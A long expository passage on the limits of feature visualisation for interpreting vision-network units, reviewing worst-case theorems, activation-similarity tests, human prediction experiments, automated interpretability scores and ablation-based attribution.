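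Proposition 1 describes what a decoder can achieve without looking at the pictures. If it always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max, its error is never more than half the range:

|f(x) − (f_min + f_max)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

According to Theorem 1, no decoder can use a unit's visualisation to guarantee an error below (f_max − f_min)/2. For any decoder and any unit f, there is a unit f′ with the same visualisation for which the decoder's largest error is at least that large.

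The proof needs only two functions, both with their minimum at x_min and their maximum at x_max. As x_min gradually changes into x_max, one function stays at its minimum for the first half of the change and then climbs to its maximum. The other climbs to its maximum during the first half and stays there. At the halfway picture the two functions differ by the full range, so any prediction for that picture is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

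Theorem 2 uses the same pair of functions to rule out even predicting whether the activation on a new picture will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. At the halfway point, one function is closer to the maximum and the other is closer to the minimum, so no single answer is right for both.

The same thing happens with three possible zebra units:

| Unit | Neither feature (0, 0) | Stripes only (1, 0) | Both features (1, 1) |
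|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: min(1, x1 + x2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average: (x1 + x2)/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three units have a minimum at (0, 0) and a maximum at (1, 1), so someone who sees only those two inputs and their activations cannot tell the units apart. For an animal with stripes and no mane, predicting 0.5 keeps the error to at most 0.5, and any other prediction risks a larger one. Natural exemplars would not help, because every zebra in the training data has both features.

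The first two units also reach their extremes at other inputs, which a diversity term might find, but the ambiguity remains without these ties. Mixing 99% of each unit with 1% of the average gives two new units, each with a single maximum and a single minimum in the same places as before. For stripes alone, the new units' activations are 0.995 and 0.005.

### How much someone would need to know already

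A person who knows something about the function might do better. Geirhos and colleagues worked through a series of assumptions, from the weakest to the strongest:

| What the person knows about the unit | Can they reliably predict its activation, at least approximately? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
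| It belongs to a trained neural network | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | In general, no | Only if the limit is low |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat pieces, like a ReLU network) | No | No |
| It is monotonic (raising the inputs only ever moves it one way) | No | No |
| It is convex (never above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) with several inputs | No | No |
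| It is affine with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The three zebra units are all monotonic and piecewise affine, so these properties don't distinguish them. Knowing that a unit is convex helps a little, reducing the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter. A limit on the slope is useful only if it is tight. If a unit with one input rises from 0 to 1 between a minimum and a maximum that are a distance of 1 apart, a slope limit of 1 forces it to follow a straight line, but a limit of 2 allows both functions from the proof.

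The method works for an affine function of one input because two points determine a straight line. Geirhos and colleagues add in their appendix that an affine function of two inputs can be recovered exactly if its minimum is at (0, 0). This is wrong when the maximum is at (1, 1). For example, (x1 + x2)/2 and 0.9x1 + 0.1x2 have the same minimum and maximum at the same points, but at (1, 0) they equal 0.5 and 0.9. The error slightly favours feature visualisation and does not change the table.

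### Why trained units may be easier

The theorems limit what can be guaranteed. They show that for every unit a decoder predicts well, one can construct another that it predicts badly, but they don't show that the second unit occurs in any real network. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case. They argue that training could easily produce their counterexamples, which are simple functions, but leave open how often it does.

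The result in the row for trained networks is weaker than it sounds, because a function counts as "trained" if it is the best fit to some dataset, even one made up for the proof. This definition excludes very few functions. Networks trained on photographs may have regularities that make their maxima informative, and in some experiments people predict activations from visualisations better than chance.

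The theorems also measure a decoder's error on the worst possible input, which could be a blend of two synthetic images that no camera would produce. A decoder might fail on that input and still correctly predict the activations for most photographs.

Real searches also include penalties, which can make the result more informative than a true maximum. For example, maximising each zebra unit's output minus (x1² + x2²) gives (0.5, 0.5) for the unit that needs either feature, (0, 0) for the one that needs both and (0.25, 0.25) for the average. These results distinguish the three units, although other functions would also produce each of them. Geirhos and colleagues similarly point out that, for affine functions, a suitable penalty makes the picture reflect the weights.

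Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler units are easier to interpret, as their theory suggests. For 84 units, they started the search from photographs that activated the unit strongly and measured how much its direction changed from step to step. People had found it easier to predict a unit's activations when the search changed direction less in its first steps (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure of simplicity, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, was not clearly related to people's performance (0.02). As they say, this is only preliminary evidence.

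### Do visualisations and photographs activate the same units?

Worst-case theorems cannot show whether ordinary networks have this problem, so Geirhos and colleagues also ran an experiment. They reasoned that if a picture explains how a network recognises zebras, it should activate mostly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of zebras do.

They used Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and visualised class units in its last layer with the 2017 method. These units suit the test because we know which class each one is supposed to recognise. For each layer, they compared the activations caused by two pictures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the layer's activations have the same order from lowest to highest for both pictures, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

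They calculated three averages for each layer: S for two photographs of the same class, D for two photographs of different classes, and V for a visualisation and a photograph of the same class. They then put V on a common scale:

normalised similarity = (V − D) / (S − D)

For instance, if S is 0.5, D is 0.3 and V is 0.35, the score is 0.25. A score of 1 means a zebra visualisation resembles zebra photographs as closely as those photographs resemble one another, while a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of pizza do.

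Comparing every class would have taken about 1,800 years, so the study used ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualisations of each, and compared a sample of the pairs of pictures. The normalised similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with NINCO, a collection of photographs of things outside ImageNet's categories, to check whether any unusual picture might do badly on this test. Two NINCO photographs of the same class had more similar activations than a visualisation and a matching ImageNet photograph, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the result, though visualisations may be much further from ordinary photographs than NINCO's pictures are.

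Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs, because it processes the two along different paths. The low scores in the early layers are weak evidence for this. Those layers record edges and colours at each position, so a picture tiled with dog faces would differ there from a photograph of one dog even if every face were accurate. The middle layers matter more, because many of their units respond to parts of objects, and a good visualisation should contain the right parts.

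Correlating two pictures' activations in a layer gives every unit the same importance. The pictures could activate the same few channels that produce the zebra score and differ in hundreds that hardly affect it. Saying that they take "different paths" through the network is a causal claim, but similar or dissimilar activations are evidence only of association. A better test would be to ablate the channels that matter most for zebra photographs and see whether the zebra visualisation loses as much of its score as the photographs do.

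Passing the comparison would not show that a visualisation is right either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that if a unit responds only to grass, a realistic picture of cows on grass could pass the comparison and still suggest the wrong explanation.

They also found that someone with access to a network can change the visualisations of its whole last layer at will while its accuracy falls only slightly, in their case from 69.1% to 68.7%.

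### A later check on class visualisations

In 2025, Görgün and colleagues tried a simpler test, which was to feed each class visualisation back into the network and see whether the network assigned it to the right class. They compared their own method, VITAL, with MACO and the 2017 Fourier method. They also asked CLIP, which had no part in making the pictures, to classify them. These are the results for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network:

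| Pictures | Network gives the right class | CLIP gives the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69% |

A picture optimised for the zebra score can fail to be classified as a zebra, because raising one score does not keep the others down, and the same patterns may raise another class's score even more. The older methods did better on ConvNeXt, a newer network, which assigned the right class to 60% and 66% of their pictures.

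VITAL has an advantage in this test because it imitates real photographs of the class, so its results are not a defence of activation maximisation. Geirhos and colleagues suggest two ways forward. One is to move away from maximising activation, as VITAL does, and the other is to build networks whose structure makes a maximum more informative.

### Units that respond to several things

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. If dogs activate such a unit slightly more than the other two, its visualisation may contain only dogs. Someone who relied on that picture would not expect a photograph of the sea to activate the unit.

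A search may also combine a unit's meanings in one image. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) notes that optimised images often mix unrelated objects, textures and patterns. Such a mixture is hard to interpret because, as with the zebra units, a unit that responds to either of two things can produce the same picture as a unit that needs both.

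The method in *DUNE* looks for a unit's multiple meanings by collecting the places in pictures where the unit is most active. One photograph can contribute several places, since different parts of it may activate the unit for different reasons. This works if every meaning appears among the strongest activations. Collecting more places makes that more likely but also adds weaker activations. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) goes further by splitting a polysemantic channel into several channels, each of which responds to one concept and can be visualised separately.

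A unit's apparent meaning can also depend on which dataset people examine. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in a language model whose most activating sentences in one dataset looked like song titles. In other datasets, its most activating sentences followed different patterns that looked just as consistent. The experiment used natural exemplars of text, but people who look at photographs from a single collection could make the same mistake.

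### Below the maximum

As the tennis-ball feature showed, looking only at the strongest activations can hide what else a unit responds to. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduced a method that labels units automatically. For the most interpretable units, the labels usually matched pictures sampled from the top 0.1% of activations, but the top 1% and top 5% included pictures only slightly related to the label.

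This is less worrying than it sounds. In a collection with 1,000 equally common categories, only 0.1% of the pictures show zebras, so even a perfect zebra detector's top 1% would consist mostly of other things. *CLIP-Dissect* likewise notes that its collection has few pictures of each complex concept. Those other pictures matter only if the unit is still active enough on them to affect the network's decisions.

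*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a unit's activations into ranges and finds that high and low ranges match different concepts. In preliminary experiments, the network used several of these ranges in its decisions.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) studied 77 class units in a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. For each unit, they found a picture that activated it very strongly, then searched for pictures that were as different as possible from the first but kept the unit's activation close to its original level. The pictures they found kept about two thirds of the activation on average.

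The search revealed changes that a single maximum could not. When Tausani and colleagues looked for large differences in the pixels, they mainly got changes in brightness and contrast, whereas looking for differences in the middle and later layers mainly produced new textures and poses. A cup unit, for example, might tolerate changes in pose that one picture of a cup would not show.

They also ran the opposite search, looking for small changes that would reduce the activation as much as possible. These lowered it by 111% on average, to below zero. A picture can therefore look like the maximum without activating the unit. However, the changes were not tiny, and they altered the picture's content instead of just adding static, so the drop in activation may have been appropriate.

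### Units that respond when something is missing

A unit can also be more active when something is absent. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises Irish setters partly by the absence of snouts typical of other breeds. Under the paper's causal definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept for a particular picture if adding the concept to that picture lowers the unit's activation.

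A unit that is suppressed by a concept is easy to build. It needs a source of positive activation and a negative weight on whatever detects that concept. For example, stripes (x1) activate the unit ReLU(x1 − x2), and a mane (x2) suppresses it. Maximising this unit gives (1, 0), a picture with stripes and no mane. Maximising a plain stripe detector, ReLU(x1), with a small penalty on the squared norm gives the same picture. But on a zebra with both features, the stripe detector has an activation of 1 and the other unit has an activation of 0.

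The picture doesn't show that the mane matters, because the search leaves it out. Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend also minimising the unit's value before the ReLU. After the ReLU, all suppressed inputs have an activation of 0, so strong and weak suppression are indistinguishable. In the example, minimising x1 − x2 gives (0, 1), a mane without stripes, while minimising x1 with the same penalty gives a blank input.

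They tested the idea on a small hand-built network that detects left-to-right movement and is suppressed by right-to-left movement. The suppression was visible in patches that minimised the detector's activation, but not in patches that activated it strongly. They also report that units in ImageNet classifiers commonly encode absences.

Olah and colleagues had already generated minimising images in 2017. Hesse and colleagues contribute an explanation of why some units cannot be understood without them. The theorems still apply when these images are used, because they assume that the decoder has the minimum as well as the maximum.

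### Using a maximum as a hypothesis

Olah and colleagues, who helped develop feature visualisation, wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and presented it as one tool to combine with others. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend it for exploring networks and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They also recommend looking at photographs from the dataset, although two units can share the same top ten photographs and still behave differently on others.

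An undated essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems gives another reason to separate exploration from confirmation. Researchers have repeatedly adjusted their visualisation methods, keeping the changes that made the pictures more intelligible. Intelligible pictures are therefore poor evidence that the units have intelligible meanings, since researchers would have kept adjusting the method if the pictures had made no sense. For one set of visualisations, Geirhos and colleagues likewise stopped the search where the picture looked best, and noted that there was no principled way to choose the stopping point.

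A visualisation can still suggest the right hypothesis. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity, including in a region known to respond to faces. Neuroscientists already knew what several regions respond to, so the results could be checked, and the visualisations recovered known preferences. However, the optimised image for the face region produced about four times as much predicted activity as a portrait photograph. The paper cautions that the model does not necessarily treat this image as a face in any everyday sense.

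A good hypothesis also has to be specific enough to test. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, uses a language model to describe what the most and least activating pictures have in common. The model is told to use concrete visual terms, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" instead of "an eye". An experimenter can test this description with a picture of a black marble. If the marble activates the unit as strongly as an eye does, the unit does not respond specifically to eyes.

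## What people can predict from feature visualisations

A picture of a black marble tests one description of one unit. Judging feature visualisation as a method takes many such tests, with people who do not already know the answers. Researchers show people a unit's feature visualisations, ask how the unit will respond to other pictures, and count the correct answers. These experiments measure how often people are right, whereas the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues concern whether such predictions can be guaranteed for every picture.

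*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

People can often guess well without any explanation, so the benefit of the images is people's accuracy with them minus their accuracy without them. If people are right 60% of the time without images and 67% with them, the images add 7 percentage points, even though 67% is well above the 50% expected by chance.

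How well people predict a unit's activation also depends on what they are asked to predict. Suppose a unit responds only to stripes, and someone has seen its strongest natural exemplars, which are all zebras with stripes and a mane. This person will correctly predict that a new zebra will activate the unit more than a teapot. But they can only guess whether covering the stripes or covering the mane will lower the activation more. In Pearl's terms, choosing between whole pictures is a question of association, and predicting the effect of covering something is a question of intervention.

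### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested the easier kind of prediction on channels in the middle of Inception-V1. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activated it as little as possible on the other. Between them were two ImageNet photographs, one with an extremely high activation and one with an extremely low activation, and participants had to pick the one with the high activation.

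Ten people familiar with convolutional networks did this for 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images made by the 2017 method, 92% with natural exemplars, and close to chance with no reference images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural exemplars and felt more confident. The result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the natural exemplars only as a simple baseline.

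A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, again found that natural images helped more than synthetic ones. With nine images of each kind, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones. With a single strongly activating image, it was 64% for synthetic and 73% for natural. The 13 participants without expertise did about as well as the ten experts. In the first experiment, channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were at most slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, so hand-picking does not explain the good results.

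One might object that natural exemplars had an unfair advantage because the test pictures were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural pictures. This is a good reply for anyone choosing a tool for that purpose, but it does not show that natural exemplars reveal what causes a unit to activate, because participants could succeed by looking for a resemblance between the exemplars and the test pictures.

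The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the search at the activation level of real photographs, the images showed hardly any meaningful features. It is therefore hard to make synthetic images that are readable and activate the channels about as strongly as real photographs do.

### Predicting the effect of covering something

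Olah and colleagues argued that synthetic images isolate the cause of an activation. If so, these images should help people predict the effect of an intervention better than natural exemplars do. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), with 323 crowdworkers and two experts completing more than 12,000 trials.

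The experimenters took a photograph that activated an Inception-V1 channel very strongly and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a uniform colour. The square hid about 16% of the picture. In one copy it was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation, so they had to work out which square hid less of what the channel responds to.

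Each crowdworker saw one of five kinds of reference material:

- nine synthetic images made by the 2017 method;
- nine natural exemplars;
- five natural exemplars and four synthetic images;
- nine natural exemplars, blurred except for the square region that activated the channel most;
- no reference images.

The analysis included 50 crowdworkers per condition, all of whom had passed checks on attention and effort. They answered questions about 18 channels, two from each of nine layers. The table compares their results with those for choosing between photographs, including results from 260 crowdworkers in an online repeat of the earlier experiment.

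| Task | No images | Synthetic images | Natural exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between photographs, laboratory | close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Choose between photographs, online | not tested | 65% | 84% |
| Choose between covered copies, online | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Participants also scored 66% to 67% with the mixed and blurred references. Only the condition without images differed significantly from the others. Synthetic images therefore raised scores by about 7 points on the occlusion task, compared with about 30 in the original laboratory task. Carelessness among the crowdworkers is unlikely to explain the smaller gain, since they had reproduced the advantage of natural exemplars in the online repeat. The two experts, who had designed the occlusion study, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

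Natural exemplars no longer had a large advantage over synthetic images when people could not answer by resemblance alone. This fits the idea that exemplars help people recognise similar pictures more than they help people isolate a cause. But synthetic images did not do better than exemplars, although the argument for optimisation suggests they would. The experiment cannot rule out a small advantage for synthetic images, since the reported margins of error, 3 to 5 points on each average, allow a true difference of about 5 points in either direction.

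### What people can guess without the images

People scored 60% without any reference images because the photographs themselves contain clues. Zimmermann and colleagues measured the accuracy of several simple rules. One was to choose the copy in which the square hid less of the main object. Another was to choose the copy in which the square covered the plainer region, such as blue sky, because covering a plain region changes little. Each of these two rules was right 63% of the time, only about 4 points below people with reference images.

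Applying the rule about the main object required human judgement, so three of the researchers labelled the photographs, and the 63% is the average of their scores. A majority vote of the three scored 70%, higher than the crowdworkers' average with any kind of reference image. Three people voting have an advantage over one person, but the result still shows how much of the task people can do by finding the main object.

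Participants who saw the same kind of reference images agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of at most 0.40), and those who saw synthetic images were relatively inconsistent. If an image clearly showed what a channel responds to, different people should draw the same conclusion from it.

People's accuracy also varied widely between channels. They did well on one channel that apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern, but worse than chance on another whose reference images had no obvious common theme. They tended to do better when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more. Eighteen channels are too few to estimate how common easy and hard channels are in the whole network.

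### What the occlusion task can miss

A square of this size cannot separate features that lie close together. Someone might learn from a visualisation that a channel responds to a dog's eye and not to its whole face, which is the kind of distinction that supporters of the method emphasise. But a square that covers the eye would probably cover much of the face too, so the correct answer would be the same in both cases, and knowing the difference would not improve their score.

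Overdetermination causes another problem. A person who knew the two-feature classifier's formula could only guess whether covering a zebra's stripes or its mane mattered more. Zimmermann and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the squares whose effects differed most, but the size of the difference still varied widely. Covering either of two squares would also have similar effects on a channel that responds to a texture across the whole picture.

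The covered copies might also have been too unnatural to be informative. The researchers compared the network's five most likely categories before and after the covering, and found an overlap for 97.8% of the pictures. This suggests that the squares did not completely disrupt the network, although a channel in the middle of the network could still respond oddly to a square's edges.

Because of these limits, the experiment could underestimate what people learn from visualisations, but its result is still not evidence that people learned more. Testing whether they did would require smaller or irregular coverings, or edits that change only one property of an object.

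### Larger and newer networks

Inception-V1 dates from 2014, and a better network might have units that are easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task of choosing between photographs with nine networks. The smallest was Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights and biases, and the largest was a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet pictures and others on 400 million pictures with captions.

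The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With natural exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, and people did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. People predicted better from natural exemplars than from synthetic images in every network tested with both. The researchers made no synthetic images for the transformers because they did not trust the available method. Training a ResNet50 to resist adversarial examples made its synthetic images more helpful, but natural exemplars still helped much more.

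The most discouraging result came when Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme test photographs for two networks. The earlier photographs had been among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet, whereas the stronger one was now at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic images and also fell sharply with natural exemplars. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of all photographs do, so people had learned very little from the images about the unit's ordinary behaviour.

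The researchers considered whether this harder test was unfair, because a unit with a separate cluster of very high activations might behave differently on its strongest pictures than on the rest. They found no such cluster in the 15 units they plotted, whose activations tapered off smoothly. This makes the test more reasonable, but a unit with a smooth curve could still change what it responds to, as the tennis-ball feature does. If the units did change in this way, the images of their maxima would still have failed to show people the change.

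Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy when people saw synthetic images. Their more confident answers were more often correct for at most two networks, compared with almost all the networks when they saw natural exemplars. Feeling that one understands a synthetic image is therefore weak evidence that one understands the unit.

### Scoring units without people

Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception-V1 this way would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. Their Machine Interpretability Score works as follows:

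1. Take the photograph that activates the unit strongly. Calculate its average similarity to the strongly activating reference images, and subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result Δ₊.
2. Do the same for the photograph that activates the unit weakly, and call the result Δ₋.
3. Convert the difference into a probability of answering correctly, p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)).
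4. Average p over 20 pairs of photographs.

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The constant α adjusts the scores to the human range. Suppose the strong photograph has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets of references, and the weak one has 0.4 and 0.5. Then Δ₊ is 0.3 and Δ₋ is −0.1. Their difference, 0.4, is positive, so p is above 0.5.

With natural exemplars, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Even a perfect score would reach only an estimated 0.82 or so, because measurements of human accuracy are noisy. A further experiment tested 236 new participants on new units from two networks, chosen by score as the easiest and hardest. As predicted, people did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

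The researchers could now compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with Inception-V1 scoring highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.54). One ResNet50's score rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then declined while its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learned simple detectors, such as ones for colours, and later replaced them with more complicated ones.

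DreamSim compares pictures without using any information about the network under study. Its success suggests that people may also solve the task largely by resemblance, although they could reach similar answers in another way. The score was above chance even for the untrained ResNet50, in which many units seemed to depend on colour. A high score therefore means that the pictures that activate a unit most strongly look alike and differ from those that activate it most weakly, but not that the unit has learned a useful concept or that anyone can predict what an edit to a picture would do.

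### Whether better-looking images help

So far, all the human studies of synthetic images have used the 2017 method or adaptations of it. MACO and VITAL produce images that look more natural, so people might learn more from them.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with 191 people, closely following the procedure of the occlusion study. Each person answered 57 questions with the 2017 images, MACO images with a transparency map, MACO images without one, or no images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people did significantly better with either kind of MACO image than with the 2017 images, which gave no significant advantage over having no images. This is direct evidence that a newer method can improve prediction, and the group without images provides the necessary control. However, no group saw natural exemplars, so the study does not show whether MACO images help more than photographs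 do.

Görgün and colleagues ran two studies for VITAL, the larger with 58 volunteers and three parts. In the first part, people rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image represented a given class name. In the second, they rated how well an image of an internal unit matched the pictures that activate the unit most. In the third, they described class images in their own words without knowing the class, and a language program measured how close each description was to the class name.

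VITAL did best in all three parts. The median similarity between people's descriptions of its images and the class name was more than 0.2 higher than for MACO or DeepInversion, which can visualise classes but not internal units. This is good evidence that people can recognise what VITAL's class images depict. It is weaker evidence about the units, because researchers already know that the espresso unit is supposed to recognise espresso. They want to know whether it relies on the coffee, the cup or the saucer, which they can't learn from people naming the drink.

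The ratings for internal units are weaker evidence. VITAL creates its images by imitating the network's response to the pictures that most activate a unit, so asking people whether an image resembles such pictures mostly tests whether the imitation worked.

The other study used four class units and nine internal units from a ResNet50. In it, 42 people made predictions, following the procedure that Fel and colleagues had taken from the occlusion study.

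| Images | Correct for class units | Correct for internal units |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |

These percentages correspond to 42 answers per method for the class units and 126 for the internal ones. On the internal units, participants gave 120 correct answers with VITAL and 112 with MACO. Even if all the answers were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance 6% to 10% of the time, depending on the statistical test. With only nine units, the result could also depend heavily on which ones the researchers drew.

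A bigger problem is that no group answered without visualisations, so nobody can calculate how much VITAL's images contributed. People who saw the 2017 Fourier images were right 87% of the time, about 20 points more than people with 2017 images in the original occlusion study. The questions were probably much easier, and participants might have answered most of them correctly from the photographs alone.

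Better-looking images clearly make it easier to name a class, and people prefer them. The best evidence that they also help people predict the effects of interventions is MACO's advantage over the 2017 images, while VITAL's further improvement is only suggestive. Neither study compared its images with natural exemplars. In earlier studies, people did as well with natural exemplars as with the 2017 images on the occlusion task, and better when choosing between photographs. An occlusion study that gave separate groups VITAL images, natural exemplars and no images would be a fairer test of whether people learn anything from the new images that they don't learn from photographs.

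## Linking a visualised feature to a particular decision

Even a correct description of a unit leaves open why the classifier labelled a particular photograph "zebra". To answer that, people combine what they learned from a visualisation with an experiment on the network:

1. The unit responds to stripes.
2. The unit was active on this photograph.
3. Changing the unit's activation changes the zebra score.
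4. Therefore, the classifier said "zebra" because of the stripes.

Each premise needs its own evidence, and each can be false while the other two are true.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to stripes | Visualisations, photographs at every level of activation, and test pictures that contain stripes and little else | The unit responds to dry grass, which is in the photograph and raises the zebra score |
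| The unit was active on this photograph | Its activation, compared with its usual level | The zebra is in deep shade and the unit's activation is zero, although switching it on would raise the score |
| Changing the unit changes the score | An intervention on this photograph | The mane activates another unit, which is enough for the full score |

An ablation averaged over thousands of photographs can't show that a unit affected the classifier's decision on a particular photograph, because the unit may matter for most photographs and not for that one.

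### True premises and a false conclusion

The conclusion does not follow even when all three premises are true. Suppose a unit responds to both stripes and fences, and the photograph shows a zebra behind a fence with its stripes hidden by shadow. The unit responds to stripes, it was active, and ablating it lowers the score, but the fence activated it.

The argument fails differently for the rewired version of the two-feature classifier. There, h1 adds up the features, h2 is any excess over one, and the score is h1 minus h2. For an animal with both stripes and a mane, setting h1 to zero lowers the score from 1 to −1, so all three premises are true of h1. Yet the same animal without stripes would still score 1.

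What the argument lacks is an experiment that starts with the stripes in the picture. It takes three runs:

1. Run the original photograph and record the score.
2. Remove the stripes from the photograph, leave everything else alone, and run it again. The drop in the score is the total effect of the stripes.
3. Run the original photograph once more, but set the unit to the activation it had in step 2. The drop is the part of the effect that travels through this unit.

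For h1 in the two versions of the classifier, the results are:

| Classifier | Animal | Drop without the stripes | Drop through h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Stripes, no mane | 1 | 1 |
| Original | Stripes and mane | 0 | 0 |
| Rewired | Stripes, no mane | 1 | 1 |
| Rewired | Stripes and mane | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, removing the stripes lowers h1 from 2 to 1, which lowers the score by one point, but it also lowers h2 from 1 to 0, which raises the score by one point. Only the animals without a mane pass the whole check. If the score fell a lot in step 2 but hardly at all in step 3, the stripes would have affected the score mainly through other units.

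The check is reliable only if the edit changes nothing but the stripes. If removing the stripes also changes the shading of the fur, step 2 measures the effect of both changes. A zero in both columns does not show that the classifier ignores stripes, because the decision may be overdetermined.

### From dumbbells to ski resorts

Researchers have been joining the two kinds of evidence, at least partly, since 2015. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated pictures for the class "dumbbell" and found that the dumbbells came with parts of a muscular arm. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that visualisation could help people correct such mistakes.

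The search that produced the dumbbell pictures required them to have some of the statistics of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. That requirement is unlikely to produce an arm by itself, so the arms in the pictures are good evidence that arms raise the dumbbell score. They are much weaker evidence that an arm decided the label of any particular photograph. The dumbbell alone might be enough for the label, with the arm adding to a score that was already high. Painting the arm out of the photograph would show whether the label depends on it.

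Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined visualisation and attribution to explain how a network classifies single photographs. For each active channel in Inception-V1 (which they call GoogLeNet), they showed a picture of the pattern that most strongly activates it, next to an estimate of how much the channel contributed to each class. Someone looking at a photograph of a Labrador retriever could then ask whether "floppy ear", rather than a single pixel, had affected the classification.

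They estimated a unit's effect by multiplying its activation by the slope of the class score:

effect of a ≈ a × ∂y/∂a

For the rewired classifier with both features present, the estimate is 2 for h1 and −1 for h2, exactly matching the ablation results. For the original classifier it is 0 for both units, because the score is flat there. The estimate therefore misses the same effects as single ablations, and outside simple cases it only approximates the effect of an intervention that nobody has carried out.

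They doubted whether units keep the same meaning from one picture to another, and whether any existing attribution method could be trusted. However, they considered attribution between neighbouring layers well founded. They also warned against reducing units to words, since the network had several floppy-ear detectors that seemed to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears.

Actual removals came next. Bau and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ablated units in a network that recognises kinds of places. They worked on a late layer of 512 units and ranked the units by their importance to each class. For "ski resort", the results were:

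| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing four units lowered ski-resort accuracy to 64.0%. Across all classes, removing each class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. A small group of units was therefore both necessary and nearly sufficient for telling a class apart from the rest.

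*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had found a similar pattern with a single unit. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Such losses barely change the average, since even a drop of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points. The paper was responding to a suggestion that studying highly selective units may be misleading because they matter little to the network.

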